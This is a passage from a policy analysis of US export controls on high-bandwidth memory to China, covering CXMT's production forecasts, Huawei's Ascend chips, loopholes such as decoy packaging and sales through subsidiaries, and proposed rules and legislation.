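Both forecasts for 2026 were probably too high. With a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, only wafers started by the end of July could be used in that year's chips, and in June CXMT was still struggling with HBM3. The limited HBM3E production it planned for November and December could not supply finished chips until 2027.

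The next table extends the wafer forecast to 2028. The last column shows how long CXMT would need to produce 208 million GB of HBM in 24 GB stacks at the current yield. The 208 million GB is the estimated capacity of the 2024 stockpile.

| End of year | HBM wafers per month | Share of CXMT's wafers | Months to match the stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 2% | 108 |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% | 18 |
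| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% | 10 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 5 |

If CXMT keeps to this schedule, a stockpile of that size will equal less than half a year of domestic production by the end of 2028. But until about 2027, CXMT could not have replaced it in a reasonable time.

Even that growth would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. The ranges are wide, but even at their extremes Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much as Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that HBM remains the bottleneck, so Huawei's output would be lower if it ran short of logic dies or packaging capacity first.

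In this model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from domestic supply in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, the computing power of Nvidia's chips per GB of memory rises from 2.7 to 9 times that of Huawei's. More Chinese HBM would therefore make up only part of Huawei's deficit.

Epoch AI considered a deliberately optimistic case for 2030 in which Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. In that case, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028.

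### Using slower memory instead

Huawei has avoided part of the shortage by building the Ascend 950PR with slower memory. Epoch AI thinks this memory is close to the LPDDR that CXMT already makes in quantity, though it may be a custom design. CXMT's fastest LPDDR5X runs at about 10.7 gigabits per second per data line, which is faster than the HBM3 standard, but each package has far fewer lines than an HBM3 stack. If Huawei used ordinary 64-line packages, it would need 19 of them to reach the 950PR's 1.6 TB/s.

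The 950PR and the 950DT can both do about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. To reach that speed, the 950PR must do at least 625 operations for each byte it reads from memory, while the 950DT, which has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, needs only 250. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte and needs two operations per token, so reading a 4,000-token prompt involves up to 8,000 operations per byte of weights. Both chips can therefore do this work at close to full speed, and HBM would add very little speed.

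When generating text for 96 users at once, a chip performs only about 192 operations for each byte of weights it reads. At that ratio, the 950DT could reach 77 percent of its peak speed and the 950PR only 31 percent, if the users' caches are left out. A data centre can therefore use the 950PR to process prompts and the 950DT to generate the answers.

Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has a similar balance of computing power and memory bandwidth, with the same bandwidth as the 950PR and graphics memory instead of HBM. Such chips can only partly replace those with HBM, which is still needed to generate answers and will be needed for a larger share of the work as reasoning models write longer ones. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no further chips with such low bandwidth, although Epoch AI notes that a severe shortage could change those plans.

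### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls push China to build the industry the United States wants to hold back. Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst, told the state-run *Global Times* in August 2026 that outside pressure would strengthen confidence in Chinese chips and lead to breakthroughs in key technologies (Zhang and Tao, 2026, *CXMT sues US Defense Department over blacklist to protect business interests*).

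Those who doubt that export controls prompted China to make its own memory usually argue that it was already trying. CXMT was founded in 2016, three years before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. The city government of Hefei supplied 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase and kept funding the company through almost a decade of losses. CXMT later licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and recruited engineers from foreign competitors. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says in its rule that China has pursued an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades.

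This history explains why China has a DRAM industry, but it explains the country's move into HBM less well. CXMT's first known purchases of HBM tools and the start of XMC's line both date from February 2024. That was ten months before the HBM rule but sixteen months after the first controls on AI chips, and American commentators were already discussing memory as the next target. The companies may have been responding to controls they expected.

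The controls also gave CXMT customers it would have struggled to win otherwise. Reuters' sources say it is going ahead with HBM3E despite low yields because Chinese chipmakers cannot get enough advanced memory. Wang and colleagues think those chipmakers would still prefer foreign HBM if they could buy it. If Samsung were free to sell to them, few would pay more for a slower Chinese product, and CXMT would earn more by using its wafers for ordinary DRAM. For HBM in particular, the critics are probably right that the controls increased China's effort.

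Restrictions on equipment reduce how much memory CXMT gets from each wafer, so more effort does not necessarily produce more memory. At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of stacks. At that yield, the 100,000 wafers a month forecast for 2028 would produce as much as 36,000 at SK Hynix's yield. Part of the difference is due to CXMT's inexperience, and nobody has measured how much is due to the controls.

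Faster domestic growth also has to replace the imports China has lost. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, but about 300,000 with domestic memory alone. They favour strict controls, and their higher figure assumes that Huawei could have bought about 40 million stacks in a year when memory was scarce worldwide. But even a fifth of that would have been several times what CXMT was likely to make.

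## Keeping the controls in force and closing their gaps

The HBM threshold is a regulation, so BIS can relax it without asking Congress, and China has reportedly asked the US government to do so. The control was still in force in late 2026, and most proposals in Washington would tighten the rules around it. But these proposals focus on AI chips and chipmaking tools, and would do little about some of the ways HBM reaches Chinese chipmakers.

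### China's request for easier access

In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that China wanted looser HBM controls as part of a trade deal, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had held three rounds of talks with China in three months. UNN's *China wants the US to ease export controls on chips*, another summary, adds that Vice-Premier He Lifeng's team had raised HBM in some of the talks. The newspaper's sources were unnamed, and the Treasury declined to comment.

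The main argument for agreeing was that the United States could get something in return. China had cut off supplies of rare earth minerals and magnets, and Patel and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US had to resume Nvidia's chip sales to restore those supplies. The US could trade access to HBM for concessions in the same way. CSIS reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had also argued that export controls in general risk "spurring the development of an ecosystem that's led by competitors". For memory, the competitor would be CXMT, which would lose customers if Chinese chipmakers could buy from Samsung again.

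A critic quoted in Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) called easing the HBM controls "a gift to Huawei and SMIC". When Nvidia sells a finished processor to China, an American company earns the revenue and Huawei loses a sale. HBM sold separately would help Huawei compete with Nvidia, and CSIS lists the HBM restrictions among the parts of the December 2024 package that helped Nvidia. A concession on memory would also be hard to reverse, because Chinese companies could build a second stockpile before the US government restored the control, even if that took only a few months.

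The United States does not appear to have granted the request. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (mid-2026) says the Trump administration had considered weakening the chip controls, but that nobody had substantively updated them since December 2024. Senate Democrats publicly pressed Trump over export controls when he met Chinese President Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

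### Rules and bills in late 2026

BIS issued a new rule on access to advanced AI chips on 16 November 2026. It requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this control excludes entry 3A090.c, which covers loose HBM. The rule also sets stricter conditions for companies that manufacture and package advanced chips.

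Congress was considering three bills. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China and press US allies to do the same. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to be trackable. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The Senate's version included all three bills, The Korea Times reported in November (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The Trump administration had suggested changes but had not endorsed them.

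On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the bills in the final defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that his was the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders, though both chambers still had to pass the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on HBM |
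|---|---|---|
| BIS rule on remote access | In force since 19 November | Stricter conditions for packaging companies, but no new data-centre control on loose stacks |
| MATCH Act | In the final defence package, not yet law | Restricts tools for CXMT |
| AI Overwatch Act | In the final defence package, not yet law | Blocks newer AI chips and the HBM inside them |
| Chip Security Act | In the final defence package, not yet law | Tracks AI chips, but not loose stacks |
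| South Korea's amended export rules | In force since 1 September | Exporters of strategic items must check the buyer and final use |

Beijing had objected to the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). American trade groups also opposed them, arguing that tighter rules would give Chinese competitors more of the world market (Hindustan Times, *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*).

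The MATCH Act would make existing controls on chipmaking tools much harder for a future president to undo. As these reports describe them, none of the three bills would do the same for the HBM threshold, so a president could still offer to relax it in a trade deal.

### A fixed or a rising threshold

The current threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimetre covers every generation from HBM2 onward. BIS could instead raise it with each new generation, so that Chinese companies could always buy memory that is somewhat less advanced than the best. According to CSIS, one of the three aims of US chip controls since 2022 has been to protect American industry's revenue by allowing sales of less advanced technology. A rising threshold would serve that aim better than a fixed one.

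The table shows the result if BIS allowed memory two generations behind the newest in production. The thresholds are rounded up from the densities calculated earlier.

| Newest generation in production | Newest generation China could buy | Threshold (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3E (2024) | HBM2E | 4.5 |
| HBM4 (2026) | HBM3 | 7 |
| The generation after HBM4 | HBM3E | 10 |

Under this design, Chinese companies would not have needed to stockpile HBM2E, because they could have kept buying it. By 2026 they could have bought HBM3 too. Four HBM3 stacks with twelve 16-gigabit dies each would give Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip 96 GB of memory and 3.3 TB/s of bandwidth. That is two thirds of the 144 GB Huawei announced for the chip and about 82 percent of its intended bandwidth. Huawei itself could not lawfully buy the stacks, but other Chinese companies could have passed them on, as Samsung's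 customers allegedly did with HBM2E.

The bandwidth a chip needs to run a task at full speed does not change when Nvidia adopts faster memory. Supporters of a rising threshold could reply that the US government only needs to preserve a lead, so it is enough to keep the threshold a fixed distance behind Nvidia's memory. But a distance of two generations would have been too short in 2024, when China's best AI chip used HBM2E.

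A fixed threshold costs South Korea some sales, but they are small compared with Samsung's total DRAM revenue. If Samsung earned a little over $5 billion from HBM in 2024 and China accounted for 20 to 30 percent, the sales at risk were worth $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. At the end of 2024, Samsung earned that much from all its DRAM in less than two weeks. By 2026 memory was so scarce that Samsung could presumably use the same factory capacity to supply other customers. The loss would matter more in a downturn. A rising threshold would help Korean companies only if they kept making old generations for Chinese customers, and in 2024 Samsung was trying to move nearly all of its HBM production to newer ones.

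Growth in Chinese production would be a better reason to relax the threshold eventually. On optimistic assumptions, CXMT could supply perhaps 1.4 million stacks for AI chips in 2026, so even modest imports would greatly increase China's total. With the number of wafers forecast for the end of 2028 and its current yield, CXMT would make about 19 million stacks a year. Imports of a generation it already made in that quantity would add less to China's supply and would take customers from CXMT. A fixed threshold with periodic reviews of Chinese output would therefore serve the control's purpose better than one that rises automatically with each new foreign product.

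A fixed threshold also gives buyers less reason to stockpile in future, because it already covers every mainstream HBM generation and leaves BIS with few new HBM restrictions to announce. A rising threshold would also remove the incentive, but only while buyers trusted BIS not to lower it again.

### Giving buyers less notice

If Samsung really shipped 7 million stacks in the 29 days before the compliance date, it shipped about 240,000 a day:

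7,000,000 ÷ 29 ≈ 241,000 stacks a day

241,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 30,000 Ascend 910Cs a day

If China received 7 million stacks in a single month, each day of delay would have given it the memory for some 30,000 more 910Cs, or about 24,000 if one package in five failed. That monthly figure is doubtful. If the 7 million stacks arrived over the whole fourth quarter, China would have received about 76,000 a day, still enough for 9,500 chips before losses.

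The simplest remedy is to enforce a control on the day it is published. BIS came close with its November 2026 rule, which took effect three days after its release. At the December 2024 rate, a three-day gap would have allowed about 720,000 stacks instead of 7 million. But *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, mentions a 90-day transition period for existing arrangements, so some companies had longer to adjust.

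Immediate enforcement is hard on exporters whose goods are already in transit when the rule appears. BIS could let those shipments through but cap the quantity at each buyer's earlier average. If Samsung delivered its other 4.4 million stacks evenly from January to November 2024, it sold about 400,000 a month, and a cap at that level would have cut the December shipments by 94 percent. Buyers could evade the cap by placing larger orders months in advance, so BIS would have to calculate the average from a period before the first reports of a control. Exporters would also need dated shipping documents, which BIS would have to check for forgeries.

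These measures would not have affected the roughly 6 million stacks that SemiAnalysis thinks China had already obtained. Buyers had months of warning and were used to new controls about once a year. Less predictable timing would make it harder for buyers to plan purchases, but also for Samsung or Micron to plan production.

BIS could have stopped sales earlier by writing to the suppliers directly. In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to China, and the 2026 rule lets BIS impose its data-centre licence requirement by informing a company of the risk. This approach suits HBM well because letters to three manufacturers would have covered almost the whole market. BIS would also have had to write to their distributors, who could have kept selling from stock. It may have needed a new legal basis for memory made in South Korea too, because HBM was not yet a separate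 item on the control list. The companies would have had no chance to comment, and they might have had to tell their investors about the lost sales.

The MATCH Act could repeat the mistake of 2024, this time with chipmaking tools. It would give US allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States acted alone, more than five times as long as the gap in December 2024. American officials consider the allies' cooperation valuable, but Chinese companies could spend those months ordering Dutch and Japanese machines.

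### Memory packaged with a processor

A smuggler can evade the rule on loose HBM stacks by packaging the memory with a cheap processor, because the rule excludes products whose "dominant function" is processing. BIS could close this gap by limiting the memory bandwidth of the whole package. It could cap total bandwidth, for example at 1 TB/s, or divide that bandwidth by the combined area of the processor and memory and apply the existing limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre.

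The table compares the two tests for four products. The first two are invented examples with HBM2E at 461 GB/s per stack. The figures for the Nvidia chips are based on an assumed logic die of 850 square millimetres, about the largest that manufacturers can make.

| Product | Bandwidth | Bandwidth per mm² of silicon | Above 1 TB/s? | Above 2 GB/s per mm²? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap 50 mm² processor, one stack | 0.46 TB/s | 2.9 GB/s | No | Yes |
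| 400 mm² network processor, two stacks | 0.92 TB/s | 1.5 GB/s | No | No |
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 TB/s | 2.5 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 3.0 GB/s | Yes | Yes |

A limit on total bandwidth would miss the smuggler's package, which contains only one stack. It would also cover legitimate processors for weather forecasting or engineering simulation, which often need a lot of bandwidth for little arithmetic. The area test would cover the smuggler's package but not the network processor. However, the smuggler could pass the test by using a processor of at least 121 square millimetres, which would be cheap to make with an old process. With one stack of HBM3E, the processor would have to measure at least 468 square millimetres, so evading the test would cost more.

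BIS could also define "dominant function" more strictly. It might presume that a package is mainly memory if HBM accounts for more than a set share of its cost. A 50 percent limit would be too broad, because HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of a genuine Nvidia AI chip. A limit of 80 or 90 percent would be safer, but exporters could stay under it by inflating the processor's price. BIS could instead ask whether the processor does enough arithmetic to need so much bandwidth. That test would wrongly treat many network processors as memory, because they use fast memory to hold passing data and do little arithmetic on it.

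A combination would probably work best. The area test could identify suspicious packages, and the exporter would then have to name the finished product and show that it uses the memory. Smugglers would need a plausible product and a working design, which cost more than a decoy. Small companies with unusual but legitimate designs would bear some of the same cost.

The November 2026 rule requires packaging companies to get a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Designers from Israel and some other countries cannot qualify for authorisation and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. But a cheap processor attached to a stack of HBM may not count as an advanced chip. If it doesn't, the rule would delay Israeli designers without stopping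 the smugglers.

The Chip Security Act has a similar limitation, because even a tracking device on every processor could not locate memory that a dealer had removed. The AI Overwatch Act would stop HBM from lawfully entering China in newer processors, but Eastland reports that Nvidia had already told investors by November 2026 that it no longer sold its licensed H200s there.

### Sales through other countries

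When a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys HBM, the seller needs a licence only if it knows who the parent is, which gives an advantage to sellers who ask few questions. The 2026 data-centre rule deals with this by presuming that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre refuses to provide information about its customers. BIS could apply the same presumption when an HBM buyer will not identify its owners or the product it is making.

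Such checks are only as reliable as the documents that buyers provide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that export controls assume someone can verify how a buyer uses a product after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not provide a way to do either. It adds that a customer turned away by one cloud provider can divide its business among several. HBM buyers could also split their orders, but because there are only three big manufacturers, BIS could add up their sales if it required regular reports.

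The burden of reporting could be small. Four American companies consumed 92 percent of the world's HBM in 2025, so BIS could exempt them and ask for monthly figures on the remaining 8 percent. It already requires monthly reports from certain American-owned buyers of AI chips in Southeast Asia and Brazil. For HBM, each report could list the buyer, the packaging site and the number of stacks, which BIS could compare with the number of finished chips. A buyer might falsely claim that many packages had failed and sell the memory inside them. To prevent this, BIS could require occasional inspections and proof that the packaging company had destroyed the failed units.

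Penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. When CSIS published its analysis, the largest administrative fine BIS had ever imposed was $300 million. Epoch AI's speculative smuggling model implies about $450 million of extra revenue for two companies in 2025, so a fine of that size would have taken only two thirds of it.

South Korea could help most with enforcement, because its customs officers can open a crate before it leaves the country. When the United States announced the HBM rule in December 2024, the South Korean trade ministry said the effect on Korean manufacturers would be limited and that they could switch to permitted forms of export (KBS World's *Hàn Quốc ứng phó với biện pháp kiểm soát xuất khẩu*). The ministry promised to consult companies and Washington but did not announce a matching control. Since September 2026, South Korea has required customer checks for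 strategic items in general.

The US government gives Seoul little incentive to go further. CSIS suggests that South Korea may prefer to be subject to American rules on chipmaking tools, because China is then less likely to retaliate against it. The United States offers an exemption from its tool rules to countries that adopt equivalent controls, and could make the same offer for HBM. Samsung would then need only a Korean licence, but the United States would lose its veto over individual sales and have to trust Seoul to refuse them. South Korea would also have to control re-exports. Patel and colleagues warn that Japan and the Netherlands have not matched American re-export rules for tools, so restricted machines can reach China through another country.

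### CXMT and its suppliers

Controls on finished HBM will become less effective as CXMT learns to make its own. Dylan Patel argued in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that the US government should have dealt with China's access to leading chipmaking equipment before restricting Nvidia's H20.

The United States already has the legal reach to do this. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a legal analysis, concludes that the 2024 foreign direct product rules affect virtually every chipmaking tool in the world, because BIS presumes that each contains an American-made or American-designed chip. Washington chose to exempt Japan, the Netherlands and other partners. It also left CXMT off the Entity List. The Japanese government had argued forcefully against listing CXMT, according to an unconfirmed DigiTimes report cited by CSIS. The same 2024 package put XMC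 on the list but created a licence exception that applied to it, which CSIS considered an even greater risk.

The MATCH Act would address most of this by naming CXMT, SMIC, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei in law. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that all of their factories and affiliates would face a presumption of denial for tools, spare parts and technical support. This would end the common evasion tactic of buying equipment for an old factory and moving it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

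For HBM, the restrictions on named companies matter more than the bill's ban on selling certain lithography machines to China. The biggest gap is that CXMT can still buy tools from Japan to etch the holes for through-silicon vias. Restricting sales to CXMT alone would not close it, because the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity to make the vias and stack the dies. Patel and colleagues therefore recommend controlling the tools for those steps throughout China. A country-wide ban would also affect makers of camera sensors and other ordinary products that use through-silicon vias, unless BIS limited it to tools precise enough for HBM.

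CXMT already has enough tools to keep producing through 2026 or 2027, so new sales restrictions would mainly slow its later growth. A ban on servicing would affect it sooner, because its machines need repairs and parts. American toolmakers already cannot service advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies can. Congress weakened the MATCH Act's servicing ban in the final negotiations. Eastland reports that toolmakers would now need American permission to do the work. The effect will depend on how often BIS grants that permission.

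Equipment controls are expensive for allies. ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue, and Patel and colleagues put the share well above 40 percent for many Japanese toolmakers in 2025. Wider controls would also encourage Chinese companies to buy from domestic toolmakers, which would then have more money to improve their tools.

Some lawmakers want to reduce CXMT's income instead. In July 2026, after learning that Apple and other American companies wanted to buy Chinese memory, they asked Lutnick to ban its import and to persuade allies to do the same (Shilov (2026), in *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*). But CXMT earns more from ordinary DRAM than from HBM, so if it lost foreign DRAM customers, it might use more of its wafers for HBM.

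### New kinds of memory

The density measure should continue to cover faster versions of HBM, but a memory maker could design a new product just below the limit. For example, a stack that measured 200 square millimetres and delivered 380 GB/s would have a density of 1.9 GB/s per square millimetre. Eight of them would supply about 3 TB/s, nearly as much as the memory in a 910C, and a seller could ship them to most Chinese companies without an HBM licence. They would take up 1,600 square millimetres, compared with about 880 for eight stacks of HBM2E. The package would be large and difficult to build, but a company with no other source of memory might accept that.

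Phone memory is further below the limit. A 64-line package of CXMT's fastest LPDDR5X delivers about 86 GB/s, so it would need a licence only if it were smaller than 43 square millimetres. BIS could lower the threshold to 1 GB/s per square millimetre, which would cover the 200-square-millimetre stack. But the lower threshold would also cover any LPDDR5X package of that speed smaller than 86 square millimetres, and could disrupt phone factories in China. An export rule also cannot stop Huawei from buying LPDDR that CXMT makes in China.

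A better remedy for specially designed products would be to control memory by the connection it uses. BIS could require a licence for any memory with more than, say, 512 data lines that is meant to sit beside a processor on an interposer. Phone and computer memory has far fewer lines, so the rule would not cover it. Manufacturers could respond by using fewer, faster lines, but these use more power and are harder to engineer. The definition should also cover memory other than DRAM, because stacked flash memory with very many data lines might otherwise be exempt.

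### The argument that hardware controls are futile

All of these remedies assume that restricting hardware can slow China's AI development. Gupta and colleagues argued in 2024 that it largely cannot. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on Nvidia's H20, a chip Tencent could then buy legally. The model performed as well as leading open models on several tests. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, 16-bit arithmetic and software that divides a model's data among many chips, all of which help a developer get more from limited hardware.

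They also argue that each new control leads to a new form of evasion. Nvidia designed a slower graphics card, the RTX 4090D, after the United States restricted the RTX 4090, and Chinese companies stockpile chips whenever they expect new rules. They propose that the US government, instead of adding more hardware controls, identify the most dangerous uses of AI, create tests for them, and train its own models on restricted hardware to estimate what Chinese developers can do.

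Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that a Chinese company could train a strong model despite the controls of 2022 and 2023. It is weaker evidence against controlling HBM, because the H20 had more memory than the common version of the H100, and Gupta and colleagues themselves stress the value of memory capacity. American companies can also use the efficiency techniques, and on many more chips. If better software doubles what everyone can do with a chip, China can train better models than before, but the gap in computing power remains.

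The strongest reply to the futility argument is that Chinese chipmakers have been short of HBM. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, 31 percent fewer than the 1,175,000 they estimated it could have made with enough memory. That is a forecast by supporters of strict controls, and Huawei later made up part of the shortage with slower memory, but other evidence also points to a shortage. A Shenzhen broker quoted about $4,000 for a stack of HBM3E in late 2026, roughly seven times the legitimate price early that year, and Chinese negotiators had asked for the HBM controls in particular to be eased. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has also said that bans on advanced chips are a bigger problem for his company than money, according to CSIS.

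The broker's price is weak evidence on its own, but Chinese buyers would have little reason to pay several times the normal price if they could easily get the memory elsewhere or replace it with better software. Gupta and colleagues are probably right that hardware controls cannot stop Chinese companies from training capable models. The HBM shortage is evidence that the controls have a more limited effect, reducing the number of AI chips China can build and raising the cost of each one.
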